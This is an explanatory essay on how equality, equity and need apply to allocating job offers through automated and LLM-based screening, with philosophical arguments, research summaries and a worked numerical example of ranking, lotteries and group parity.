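# Equality, Equity and Need in Allocating Jobs, and Why Algorithmic Fairness Criteria Conflict

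## How automated screening hands out job offers

Automated screening uses software to sort job applicants, often before anyone at the employer has read an application. The software estimates how suitable each applicant is, and the employer uses the estimate to decide whom to interview or hire. When there are more applicants than posts, any such system also applies some view of who has the strongest claim to a job, and three principles compete. Under equality, every applicant has the same claim. Under equity, offers go to the applicants with the most merit or the most to contribute. Under need, they go first to the people who would be worst off without the work.

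Computer scientists have defined mathematical criteria for whether predictions are fair to different groups, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that some of these criteria cannot be met at the same time except in special cases. Whether that proof forces a choice among equality, equity and need depends on what kind of good a job offer is and on how a screening system decides who gets one.

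### Why a job offer cannot be shared out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists jobs alongside income, wealth and welfare as things that principles of justice might distribute. Jobs differ from money, though. A firm with a bonus fund can pay everyone the same, pay in proportion to sales, pay extra to an employee with a sick child, or combine these approaches.

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), an article on how institutions use predictions to allocate goods, describes a class of problems that includes hiring. The good is scarce, meaning that more people want it than can have it. It is indivisible, like a donated kidney, because half of one is worth little or nothing. It is also rival, so if one person has a unit of it, nobody else can have the same unit. For simplicity, the article also assumes that all units are alike. Jobs only roughly meet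 these conditions, since two people can share a post and an employer could usually create more posts by spending less on something else. But at the moment of screening, the number of offers is normally fixed, and each goes to one person.

Because a job offer can't be divided, a principle about shares has to become a principle about chances or rank order. The nearest substitute for equal shares is a lottery in which each of *n* applicants has the same probability, *X*/*n*, of getting one of *X* offers. Equity calls for proportional shares, but an applicant who would do twice as much work can't receive two offers, so equity becomes a ranking with a cut-off. The last person above the line gets a whole job and the first person below it gets nothing, however small the difference between them. Need also becomes a ranking, with the worst-off at the top. An employer who wants to combine merit and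 need still has to rank applicants, for example by adding up weighted points for both, or by ranking on one and using the other to break ties.

### Where the three principles come from

The set of three goes back to Morton Deutsch, an American social psychologist who also helped found the study of conflict resolution. When he took up the subject in the early 1970s, his field had in effect one theory of justice, equity theory. It holds that people regard a distribution as just when everyone's outcomes stand in the same ratio to what they put in. For two people X and Y, with outcomes *O* and inputs *I*, the condition is

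*O*<sub>X</sub> / *I*<sub>X</sub> = *O*<sub>Y</sub> / *I*<sub>Y</sub>

J. Stacy Adams, who gave the theory this form, tested it by hiring students as proofreaders. He and his colleagues led some of them to believe they were underqualified for the standard rate, then paid them that rate anyway. To make up for this, those on piece rates caught more errors per page, and those on hourly pay got through more pages. Deutsch (1982), in *A „méltányosság elmélet" kritikai áttekintése*, a critical review of equity theory published in Hungarian, notes that later studies firmly supported the prediction that underpaid people cut their effort, but that the evidence on overpaid people was inconsistent.

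Deutsch disputed the idea that justice consists only of this ratio. In *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology*, Deutsch (1999) recalled that he became dissatisfied with equity theory while reviewing the literature for two of his papers. One of them, "Equity, Equality, and Need" (1975), compared the three principles. In *Addressing Injustice*, Coleman (2017) writes that Deutsch also objected to the Western, economic and utilitarian assumptions behind the research of the time.

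Deutsch's best counterexample is a family that spends far more on a sick child than on anyone else. An equity theorist can defend the formula by saying that all family members contribute equally by being members, and that illness has lowered the child's outcomes, so the extra money restores the balance. Deutsch replied that stretching "input" and "outcome" that far makes them meaningless. He also disputed the practical argument for equity, that groups produce more when they reward members by contribution. His own experiments gave considerable evidence that groups can be more productive when they share rewards equally.

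Deutsch hypothesized that a cooperating group's dominant principle depends on its main goal. Equity would dominate if the goal was economic productivity, equality if it was enjoyable social relations, and need if it was the members' welfare and personal development. He expected most real groups to have several of these goals at once, and to run into conflict unless they could keep the goals apart or let one dominate.

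This is a prediction about which principle people will use, and Deutsch did not endorse equity even for economic groups. He argued that a group that wants to be productive has good reason to give roles and tools to its ablest people, but that it doesn't follow that they should also receive proportionally larger rewards. He wanted need to count in how a group shares what it produces. He also feared that people who gain power through large rewards would bend the system to keep those rewards after their contribution had shrunk. A job offer is hard to place in this scheme because it is both a role and a reward. It puts someone in charge of a task, and it also brings that person a wage, social standing and often a sense of purpose. Much of the disagreement over hiring arises because some people focus on the role and others on the reward.

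### Two meanings of "equity"

Deutsch uses "equity" to mean reward in proportion to merit or contribution. In "diversity, equity and inclusion", the word means nearly the opposite, which is adjusting treatment to people's circumstances so that disadvantage does not determine the outcome. A manager who promises "equitable hiring" in this second sense may be promising to depart from reward by merit or contribution.

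Psychologists also define equity in different ways. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Deutsch's narrow definition with the broad one of the equity theorist Elaine Walster, which covers all differences between individuals, including needs. In the paper's example of nurses' shifts, a nurse who has worked many unpopular shifts, such as Christmas Eve, earns more flexibility later under equity in Deutsch's sense. Under need, the flexibility goes to a single parent who has trouble combining the job with child care. Both would count as equity on Walster's definition, so the word would no longer distinguish the two claims. From here on, "equity" has only the narrow meaning. Claims based on disadvantage come under need, or under equality if they concern equal treatment of groups.

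### The prediction step and the decision step

Suppose an employer has chosen equity and wants to hire the applicants who will do the job best. It cannot know their future performance when it hires, so the process has two parts.

In the prediction step, a system estimates the *target variable*, the unknown fact about an applicant that the employer cares about, such as "would perform well in the job". It learns which features of an application go together with good performance, using data on people whose outcome is already known, typically past employees. It then applies that pattern to give each new applicant a *score* from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the target variable is true of that person. In the decision step, a rule such as "make offers to the 70 highest scorers" turns scores into offers.

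The same prediction can be used to allocate opportunities by merit or by need. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes a hypothetical university department that predicts each researcher's future h-index, a measure of how many papers someone has written and how often others cite them. The department could follow merit and invite the top tenth of applicants to interview for a permanent post, or follow need and offer a career-support programme to the bottom tenth of its current staff. Improving the prediction would not settle which rule is right. A third rule, equality, could be applied by lottery, without any prediction.

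Separating the steps also helps locate a fault. A bank's rule of lending to those most likely to repay might be defensible, yet the bank would still wrong its female customers if its system underestimated how often women repay. The article uses "fairness" only for the prediction and "justice" only for the rule, and it maintains that the two never conflict.

Practice is usually less tidy, because someone has to choose the target variable before either step can begin. Deutsch gives the example of a teacher who decides to grade by effort and must then say whether effort means the number of pages in an essay, the number of references, or the weight the student lost while writing it. An employer who hires on merit has the same problem. Supervisors' ratings, first-year sales and length of stay are all plausible measures of a good employee, but they will not put the same applicants at the top.

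### What the tools do now

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published a report on automated recruitment on 31 March 2026. The ICO drew on more than 30 employers who had volunteered to talk to it, so its findings may make the industry look better than it is. Technology's Legal Edge (2026), covering the report, describes tools that screen CVs, score suitability, run online assessments and analyse behaviour. Employers most often automate the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. The ICO's main finding, quoted by Chambers, is that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

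The newer products use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read résumés. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 job roles and compared six ways of asking for a judgment: a yes-or-no decision, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a separate assessment of each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of a list. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice.

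A yes-or-no answer also combines the two steps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instructed 14 models to act as a hiring manager and say in one word whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. An employer who used a model this way would not see a probability, choose a cut-off or directly control how many people passed.

When a product gives scores, they may not be stable. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied once to each listing, using the same CV but a different test candidate each time. *Humanless Resources?* reports that the identical CVs received different scores on both platforms, and that the gaps on Talenteria were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Two products are a small sample, but the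 result is a reason to be cautious about treating a score as a fixed property of an applicant. The theory of fair prediction usually treats scores as fixed, and so does the example below.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

An applicant is *positive* if the target variable is true of them and *negative* if it is false. If the target is "would perform well" and the favourable decision is an offer, there are four possible cases.

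| | Would perform well | Would not perform well |
|---|---|---|
| Receives an offer | True positive | False positive |
| Receives no offer | False negative | True negative |

A false positive is a disappointing hire, which the employer usually discovers within months. A false negative is a good worker whom the employer turned away. Employers rarely discover this second mistake because the applicant never does the job. This is one reason data on past hires give a one-sided picture of how well a screen works.

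An employer can use the counts in the table (TP, FN, FP and TN) to calculate two rates separately for each group. The *true-positive rate* is the share of positive applicants who get an offer, or TP / (TP + FN). The *false-positive rate* is the share of negative applicants who get an offer, or FP / (FP + TN).

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its applicants who are positive. It describes the people who applied and may be a poor guide to the group at large. For example, a recruitment drive that brings in many weaker candidates lowers the base rate, even though nobody's ability has changed. The *selection rate*, which the employer determines, is the share of the group's applicants who receive an offer or, at an earlier stage, pass the screen.

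The *threshold* is the lowest score that earns an offer. Lowering it can only add offers, so true positives and false positives both tend to rise. When the number of posts is fixed, that number and the spread of scores together determine a common threshold, so the employer cannot choose it freely. If many applicants share the threshold score, the employer also needs a way to choose among them.

### Two hundred applicants, seventy offers

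An invented case with fixed numbers lets readers compare the principles directly. An employer has 70 identical posts to fill and 200 applicants, 100 from a group called Blue and 100 from one called Green. The groups stand for any division that people worry about in hiring, such as sex or ethnicity. The screening system gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would perform well | Would not perform well |
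|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Green | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Green | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 64 |

The employer sees the first three columns but could learn what is in the last two only by hiring everyone. In both groups, 80% of applicants who score 0.8 would perform well, as would 20% of those who score 0.2, so the score neither overstates nor understates either group's prospects.

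The groups nevertheless differ in their base rates, the share of applicants who would perform well, which is 50% for the 100 Blues and 32% for the 100 Greens. The example leaves the cause open. Worse schools, earlier discrimination or chance differences in who applied could all produce such a gap, and the cause may well matter to what the employer ought to do about it. In total, 82 applicants would do the job well, but there are only 70 posts, so even an employer with perfect foresight would have to reject some good applicants.

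Seventy of the applicants, 20 Blue and 50 Green, are in hardship, meaning that they would be badly off without the job. Within each group, hardship is unrelated to the score. A fifth of the Blues are in hardship whether they score 0.8 or 0.2, and so are half of the Greens.

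## Equity: offers to the best qualified

Equity theory is easiest to see in wages, because an employer can divide them as finely as it likes. *Inequity in Social Exchange* (Adams, 1965) defines inputs as whatever workers bring to a job and expect a return for, such as education, experience, skill, seniority and effort. Outcomes are what workers get back, including benefits such as pay and status and drawbacks such as monotony and bad working conditions. Inputs and outcomes are each a weighted sum, because people don't give every input the same importance. A subordinate can therefore earn less than the boss without feeling cheated, provided the boss also has greater inputs.

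The idea is much older than Adams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) traces it to Aristotle. In its example, A and B have equal merit and C has twice as much, so a just division of 100 units gives A and B 25 each and C 50.

Job offers are indivisible, so the ratios of outcome to input can't be equal. If an offer counts as an outcome of 1 and a rejection as 0, every rejected applicant has the ratio 0/*I* = 0, and every successful one has 1/*I*, which is more than 0 however large *I* is. Offers can still follow the order of inputs. An applicant should not be rejected while someone with a smaller input gets an offer. Applying this condition to every pair of applicants gives the employer the ranking with a cut-off that equity requires.

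Adams was describing when people feel wronged, and people disagree about which inputs count. He mentions a bank where clerks born in Paris resented earning the same as colleagues from the provinces who did identical work, because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved more. The management knew where the clerks came from but did not think it relevant to pay. Whether the Parisians had a real grievance is a moral question, and philosophers have tried to answer that kind of question for jobs.

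### Why the best qualified might deserve the job

In "Deserving Jobs" (1999), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the political philosopher David Miller describes a widely held view that "justice demands that the job be offered to the best-qualified applicant". Part of the view's appeal is that it explains in the same way why choosing by race, sex or religion and hiring one's nephew are unjust, since both pass over the person with the most merit.

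Miller bases his own argument for hiring by merit on pay. He holds that people who produce something together should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute, and most of them can earn those rewards only if someone gives them a job. Hiring by merit, he argues, generally brings about "the closest correspondence between individuals' contributions and their rewards". If an employer passes over the best candidate, she can complain that the employer has stopped her from earning what her potential contribution would have brought. The wage can be proportional to contribution even though the job offer is all or nothing. Miller thinks that desert governs only one kind of relationship, in which people cooperate as a means to their own ends. He leaves others to equality and need, a division close to Deutsch's.

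George Sher argues that hiring the best qualified applicant shows respect for all the applicants. People become nurses or engineers through years of choices. An employer who looks only at their ability to do the work lets those choices affect the result, and so takes "seriously the potential agency of both the successful and the unsuccessful applicants". If the employer hires a cousin for being family, the other applicants' preparation has no effect on the result.

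Other philosophers appeal to the fit between a person and a job. Aristotle thought that the best flutes should go to the best players, regardless of birth. Similarly, part of the idea of a widget-making job may be that it should go to whoever is best at making widgets. Joel Feinberg was unsure how anyone could verify such judgments, and compared them to the judgment that crimson and orange clash, which someone who doesn't see the clash has no reason to accept.

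In *Justice in Hiring*, Carey (2024) rejects the arguments from pay and from agency, along with two simpler ones. The first is that the best-qualified applicant may have worked hardest for the job, but a gifted person may be the best qualified after hardly trying. The second is that the best-qualified applicant may have trained expecting merit to decide, but an employer can address this by announcing a different rule in advance. Carey takes both replies from *Should the best qualified be appointed?* by Segall (2012), who finds no ground for the claim that people have a right to the jobs for which they are best qualified.

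Carey points out, against Miller, that an employer could hire a less qualified person at a lower wage and tie later pay rises to performance, so that pay still matched contribution. That works only if the employer can set each person's wage. With 70 identical posts at one fixed wage, a weaker hire is paid the same for contributing less. Carey has a stronger answer to Sher, which is that an employer also respects people's agency when it recognizes that their efforts have made them good enough for the job, and that any of them could use the job to do more with their lives. Sher's argument does seem to count more clearly against nepotism than for choosing the best candidate over one who is nearly as good.

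### Desert and usefulness

Thomas Mulligan, a philosopher who defends meritocracy, notes that people usually justify hiring the best qualified applicant by appealing either to desert (the applicant deserves the job) or to efficiency. The owner of a widget factory, for example, will generally make the most money by hiring whoever is best at making widgets. The two reasons nearly always favour the same person, so they are easy to confuse.

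The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates them with an example of two applicants to such a factory. Daryl is faster, more careful and more collegial than John. But the factory is full of racists who dislike Daryl's race, so he would make fewer widgets per hour there than John would. Daryl still has more merit, so he should get the job if justice requires hiring by merit. An owner who cares only about output would hire John.

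They also differ over who has a complaint when an employer passes over the best applicant. If hiring by merit is only a way to raise output, an employer who takes the second-best applicant has wasted money, and the best applicant is unlucky but not wronged. The efficiency principle in *From fair predictions to just decisions?* ranks candidates by how much giving them the good, here a job, would raise the valued outcome. An excellent engineer who would do equally valuable work for a rival firm adds little to society's output by getting this post, but she deserves it just as much.

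Adam Swift and Gordon Marshall accept allocating people to occupations by merit, because a society is most productive when people do what they do best, but they deny that this gives anyone a claim to higher rewards. An employer who shares their view can rank applicants exactly as one who believes the best qualified deserve the job. If other goals conflict with the ranking, the first employer can trade output against them, but the second must weigh them against an applicant's rightful claim, which is harder to set aside.

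### What a screening system can measure

People who agree that rewards should follow desert still disagree about what makes someone deserving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on distributive justice lists three main proposals, which are the value of people's contribution, the effort they put in, and the costs they bear in doing the work. In *In Defence of Desert*, Miller imagines an agile person and a clumsy person who try equally hard to rescue a cat from a tree, but only the agile one succeeds. His colleague Jerry Cohen insisted that the owner must thank them equally, and Miller disagreed. In hiring, another possible basis for desert is expected performance, which *From fair predictions to just decisions?* counts as a future contribution.

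A screening system has only partial information about past contribution. A CV lists posts, sales figures or publications, but it rarely shows how much one person contributed to a team's result, and someone applying for a first job has little to list. Effort is harder to assess. Miller observes that intentions are often unobservable, so institutions that try to reward desert usually reward what people have achieved. Sacrifice is visible only if an applicant mentions it, for instance by explaining that she worked nights while taking her degree.

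Expected performance is the only basis that a system can estimate for every applicant, provided it has data on how earlier employees performed. Automated equity therefore usually means ranking applicants by expected performance. This fits the efficiency argument, but it is less clear that it fits desert, since applicants have not yet done the work that the score predicts.

### From the target variable to the offers

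In the running example, the target variable is "would perform well". The employer ranks the applicants by the system's score and makes offers from the top until the posts run out. The 70 applicants who scored 0.8 exactly fill the 70 posts, so the employer needs no tie-break.

Fifty of the offers go to Blues and 20 to Greens. Of these 70 people, 56 would perform well (40 Blue and 16 Green) and 14 would not. No other rule based on these scores has a higher expected number of good hires, because replacing a high scorer with a low scorer lowers that number by 0.6. The employer also turns away 26 people who would have performed well, 10 Blue and 16 Green.

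The selection rates are 50% for Blues and 20% for Greens. A defender of equity will answer that the employer has treated a Green with 0.8 exactly like a Blue with 0.8, and that claims to jobs belong to individuals. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also holds that moral claims come primarily from persons, not groups, and grants that employers have a legitimate interest in predicting performance. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because hiring on statistical information tends to reinforce the inequalities between groups that produced the statistics.

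The employer could keep Adams's ratio, at least before the result is known, by holding a lottery in which chances are proportional to scores. A high scorer would have about a 68% chance of an offer and a low scorer about 17%. On average, though, 22 of the 70 offers would go to low scorers while 22 high scorers went without, and the expected number of good hires would drop from 56 to about 43. Every high scorer who missed out could point to someone less qualified who got an offer. Anyone persuaded by Miller's argument would see that complaint as a reason to rank candidates by score instead.

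### Luck in talent and schooling

The American philosopher John Rawls argued that nobody deserves anything on the basis of merit, because all merit comes from "fortunate family or social circumstances". People do not choose the genes or upbringing that make them clever.

Miller replies that we can judge what someone deserves without looking this far into the causes of their performance. Usain Bolt deserved a gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds. To say so, we have to assume that Bolt himself drove his legs forward, intending to win, but we don't have to work out how much of the performance came from good genes and how much from training. Miller adds that desert does not determine the size of rewards, so we can believe in it and still think that top executives earn absurdly large salaries.

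The reply is convincing about credit, but less so about the runner who lost because nobody let her train. Defenders of meritocracy mostly accept this, and demand equal opportunity as well as selection by merit. They often compare selection to a race, where giving the medal to whoever finishes first is fair only if nobody had a head start. On this view, if worse schools explain why fewer Greens in the example would perform well, some Blues have a weaker claim to their offers than their scores indicate.

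Meritocrats usually propose better schooling as the remedy and generally oppose quotas. That is reasonable advice to a government, but it gives an employer with 200 adult applicants and a list of vacancies little guidance beyond ranking them as they are. Miller's point about the size of rewards doesn't help much either, since the employer can't reduce a job offer to match a weaker claim. The objection about luck doesn't affect the efficiency argument, because a worker is just as useful whether her skill came from luck or effort.

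### Deserving a job before doing it

Desert is normally backward-looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts deserved payment, which is for present or past work, with incentives, which aim to bring something about in the future. A predicted performance is an inference from what other people with similar features have done, rather than work the applicant has done, and an applicant may object to being treated as a statistic. Hinsch describes an ambitious woman whose prospective employer expects women to leave leadership posts early. She has never considered leaving, and might tell the employer, "Don't judge me by my group!"

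One reply is that applicants already have the qualities that earn them the job when they apply. Miller's argument for hiring by merit rests on the qualities that will enable people to contribute, and the score is only evidence of these, as an exam mark is evidence of knowledge. This reply is persuasive when the score is based on skills or experience, but much weaker when it is based on features merely correlated with performance, like the sex of Hinsch's applicant. More information about her would improve the estimate, but Hinsch concedes that her sex could still count against her after the employer had considered everything else.

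Schmidtz (2008), in *How to Deserve*, argues more boldly that people can deserve an opportunity through what they do after receiving it. A new employee who makes good use of the job shows that she deserved it. This fits hiring well, since nearly everyone who starts a job has yet to justify the offer. But it doesn't particularly favour high scorers. In the running example, 82 applicants would do the work well, and on Schmidtz's view all of them could come to deserve the job if they got it, though under ranking 26 of them don't get the chance.

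### Whether the target is merit

A ranking of applicants is only as good as the measure it uses. If the factory that rejected Daryl trained a system on widgets per hour, the data would reflect the effects of his colleagues' racism, and the system would score people like him lower. Supervisors' ratings can reflect prejudice more directly. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as merit. Being personable helps a salesperson sell more, and it seems to be a real qualification. Being the same race as racist customers also increases sales, but it does not seem to be a real qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether good looks are one.

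The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Mulligan's *Justice and the Meritocratic State* raises the same worry more generally. Nearly everyone accepts a thin idea of meritocracy, that people should get their due. Applying it requires a thick version that specifies what counts in a particular case, and people regularly disagree about that.

Defenders of equity can reply that this objection accepts their principle. Someone who protests that sales figures are a poor measure of a good salesperson still wants merit to decide, and wants the employer to measure it better. That is a fair answer to a critic of one badly chosen target. But equity still faces a practical problem that the other principles don't share to the same degree, because an employer can't claim to hire the best qualified unless it has tools that let it identify them.

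### Do language models pick the better résumé?

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether language models choose the better-qualified candidate, using pairs of résumés constructed so that one candidate was better. Most earlier studies had compared how often models select people from different groups, for example by swapping the names on résumés. Studies of accuracy had mostly checked whether models agreed with human recruiters, who also make mistakes.

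They collected 186 job advertisements in 25 categories and split each into required and preferred qualifications. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote résumés that met exactly the requirements. They made stronger candidates by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker ones by removing the same number of required ones. Nine models then judged pairs of candidates, and could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The table shows how often some of these models chose the better candidate. Where it gives two figures, the lower is for résumés written by Claude and the higher for those written by Gemini.

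| Model | Candidates one qualification apart | Candidates three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The model in the bottom row looks very poor compared with picking at random, which would be right half the time, but 94% of its errors were refusals to choose. Most of the other models also erred mainly by declining to choose, and the median model preferred the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors. The exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors. The difference matters a lot to an employer, because a person can review a pair that the model left undecided but will probably not notice a confident wrong choice.

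Models also had trouble recognizing a tie. When two résumés had the same qualifications in different words, with added signals of race or gender, most models still chose one in more than a tenth of cases. They sometimes invented reasons, such as better formatting when both résumés were formatted alike.

The closest comparisons matter most for equity, because applicants far above or below the cut-off are easy to place, while those near it may differ by a single qualification. The models did worst on these close comparisons. Consistency also matters, because if a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices can't be turned into a ranking for making offers.

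Real hiring is probably harder than the test. When the researchers used anonymized résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points. But larger and newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study date from 2025, so current models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

Even a perfect score would establish only part of what equity needs. The test defines the better candidate in each pair as the one with more of the qualifications listed in the advertisement, counting each equally. Choosing that candidate every time would show that the model compares résumés with advertisements correctly, but not that the listed qualifications make anyone good at the job. The employer has to check that against the work of the people it hires.

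## Equality: equal chances for applicants or equal rates for groups

Because a job offer can't be divided into equal shares, someone who believes in equality has to say what else should be equal. In the running example, the employer could give every applicant the same chance of an offer by holding a lottery. It could make offers to the same share of Blues as of Greens, which is statistical parity. Equality might instead require that everyone had an equal opportunity to become qualified, which concerns schools and families more than employers. A hiring process can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

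### A lottery among equal claims

The philosopher John Broome gave a leading argument for lotteries in "Fairness" (1990). Broome argues that a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her, not merely when her having it would bring some benefit. An employer might gain by hiring the mayor's nephew, but that doesn't mean it owes him the job.

Broome thinks that fairness is about how well people's claims are met relative to each other, so equal claims call for equal treatment. If two applicants have equal claims to a single post, hiring either one treats them unequally. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the only perfectly fair course is to hire neither. That would waste the job, and Broome accepts that the benefit of filling it can outweigh the unfairness. A lottery still gives the job to only one applicant, but it treats them equally in one respect by giving both the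 same chance, which makes it fairer than simply choosing one of them.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager defend lotteries more simply, as a way to divide an indivisible good into equal shares of probability. Piller objects that nothing is left over when people divide a cake, whereas one person still gets the whole job after a lottery. Broome's argument avoids this problem because it doesn't treat a chance as a piece of the good.

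Equal chances may not be enough to satisfy the losers. Spiekermann (2021) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that it should also be possible to tell them truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. An employer who draws lots can say this to everyone it rejects, while one who ranks by score can say it only to people near the cut-off.

In the running example, choosing by lottery roughly halves the number of good hires compared with ranking. With 70 offers for 200 applicants, each person has a 35% chance of an offer. The employer can expect 17.5 good hires among the Blues and 11.2 among the Greens, or about 29 in all, compared with 56 under ranking. Each group gets 35 offers on average, although in any one draw the Blues could easily get as few as 29 or as many as 41.

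### When some claims are stronger

A lottery over all 200 ignores any difference in their claims. It would give someone who has never been on a hospital ward the same chance of a nursing post as a nurse with ten years' experience. Broome argues that people should receive goods in proportion to the strength of their claims. For an indivisible good, he recommends a weighted lottery, which gives everyone with a claim some chance and those with stronger claims a better one. He argues that if two people with equal claims should each have a 50% chance, it is implausible that one of them should have no chance if her claim is slightly weaker.

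Brad Hooker, another philosopher, replied with a case in which one claim is far stronger than the other. One person needs a medicine to save her life, and another needs it to save his little finger. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving it to the first person outright, and no reason to run even a one-in-a-thousand risk that the second wins it. Piller thinks this example mixes up fairness with the size of the benefit, and offers a cleaner one in which two people finish a task early and one of them can go home. A lottery seems a good way to decide if one did only slightly more of the work, but if one did far more, a lottery that sent the other home would seem unfair. Piller adds that Broome's own theory doesn't recommend a lottery when claims are very unequal, because too much unfairness would result if the weaker claimant won.

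Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt the proportional rule altogether. They say that Broome finds it plausible but gives no argument for it, and that fairness may just require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They also point out that even if the ideal is to give each candidate some chance, but no certainty, of getting the job, a system that does this isn't always better than one that doesn't. If the ideal chances are 90% and 10%, giving the job outright to the stronger candidate comes closer to them than tossing a coin does.

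Similarly, if scores in the running example measure the strength of claims, Broome's ideal is the lottery that keeps Adams's ratio, which gives high scorers a chance of about 68% and low scorers about 17%. Ranking by score differs from those chances by 32 and 17 percentage points, while a lottery with equal chances for everyone differs by 33 and 18. So even on Broome's view, ranking is slightly closer to the ideal than the equal lottery.

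### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Lotteries are easier to justify when nobody can tell whose claim is stronger. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from Broome but base much of their argument on model error. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant. An employer who strictly follows one of them may reject her only because the employer happened to train that model rather than the other.

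One proposal is a partial lottery, which gives places outright to the strongest candidates, rejects the weakest, and fills the remaining places by a weighted draw among those near the cut-off. In one version, half the places go to the top candidates and the other half go by lottery to the next group down, which has twice as many people as there are places left. In simulations, this lowered the expected share of successful selections by less than five percentage points.

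The researchers also tested the idea on Swiss records of unemployed people, where the aim was to help the quarter most likely to stay out of work for a year. Drawing lots near the cut-off for half the places reduced accuracy by 0.8%. A more careful method trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom every model put in the top quarter were certain to get help, and the chance for everyone else depended on how many models put them there. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery, and the share of correct selections fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. In cases like this, the employer or agency loses very little accuracy by using a lottery, because the ranking near the cut-off carried little information.

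Research funders such as the Swiss National Science Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council already use partial lotteries. Many funders describe them as tie-breaks between proposals of equal quality, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The lotteries also save time, since panel members can "agree to disagree" about close cases and leave them to chance.

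However, the usual design also has arbitrary cutoffs. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins one award, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the other. If one reviewer gives the fourth-best proposal one more point, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to a third, while the other two proposals' chances fall to a third. In real data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss funder, a one-point change in a single review could shift a candidate's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

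Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes chances rise steadily with the score. For a candidate with estimated quality *u*<sub>i</sub>, the probability of selection is

*p*<sub>i</sub> = min(1, max(0, *w* *u*<sub>i</sub> + *b*))

The slope *w* sets how much quality matters. The constant *b* is the same for everyone, and the selector chooses it so that the probabilities add up to the number of places. Anyone whose result is below 0 has no chance of a place, and anyone whose result is above 1 is certain to get one.

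In the running example, with the score as the measure of quality, a slope of 0 gives the equal lottery. A slope of 1 requires *b* = −0.06, so high scorers have a 74% chance and low scorers 14%, and the employer can expect about 45 good hires. At a slope of 1.5, the chances are 93.5% and 3.5%, with about 53 good hires. At a slope of 5/3 or more, the rule is the same as ranking.

The example also makes partial lotteries look worse than they often are, because the cut-off falls in the wide gap between the two scores, with no near-equals on opposite sides. Real scores usually bunch together around the cut-off, and a lottery there lowers the average score of those selected much less.

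### Equal rates for Blues and Greens

None of these lotteries uses group membership. The one with a slope of 1 would on average give 44 offers to Blues and 26 to Greens. Statistical parity instead requires equal offer rates for the two groups, so each gets 35 offers. If the employer fills each group's places from the top, it draws lots among the 50 high-scoring Blues for 35 posts, for an expected 28 good hires. The 20 high-scoring Greens all get offers, and 16 of them would perform well. The remaining 15 Green offers go to low scorers, of whom three would perform well, bringing the expected total to 47 good hires.

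| Rule | Blue, score 0.8 | Blue, score 0.2 | Green, score 0.8 | Green, score 0.2 | Good hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by score | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56 |
| Equal lottery | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 29 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 1 | 74% | 14% | 74% | 14% | 45 |
| Equal group rates, from the top | 70% | 0% | 100% | 19% | 47 |

The percentages are each applicant's chance of an offer. Parity produces nine fewer good hires than ranking, because 15 low-scoring Greens replace 15 high-scoring Blues.

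The moral case for parity doesn't depend on the groups having equal ability, though some of its defenders assume that they do. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) suggests that where past mistreatment explains a gap in base rates, equal rates may be closer to fair than selection on those base rates. Suppose the Greens have lower scores because earlier discrimination put them in worse schools. An employer who ranks by score then disadvantages them a second time. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice, which means treating a past wrong, or its effects, as a reason to leave the victim still worse off.

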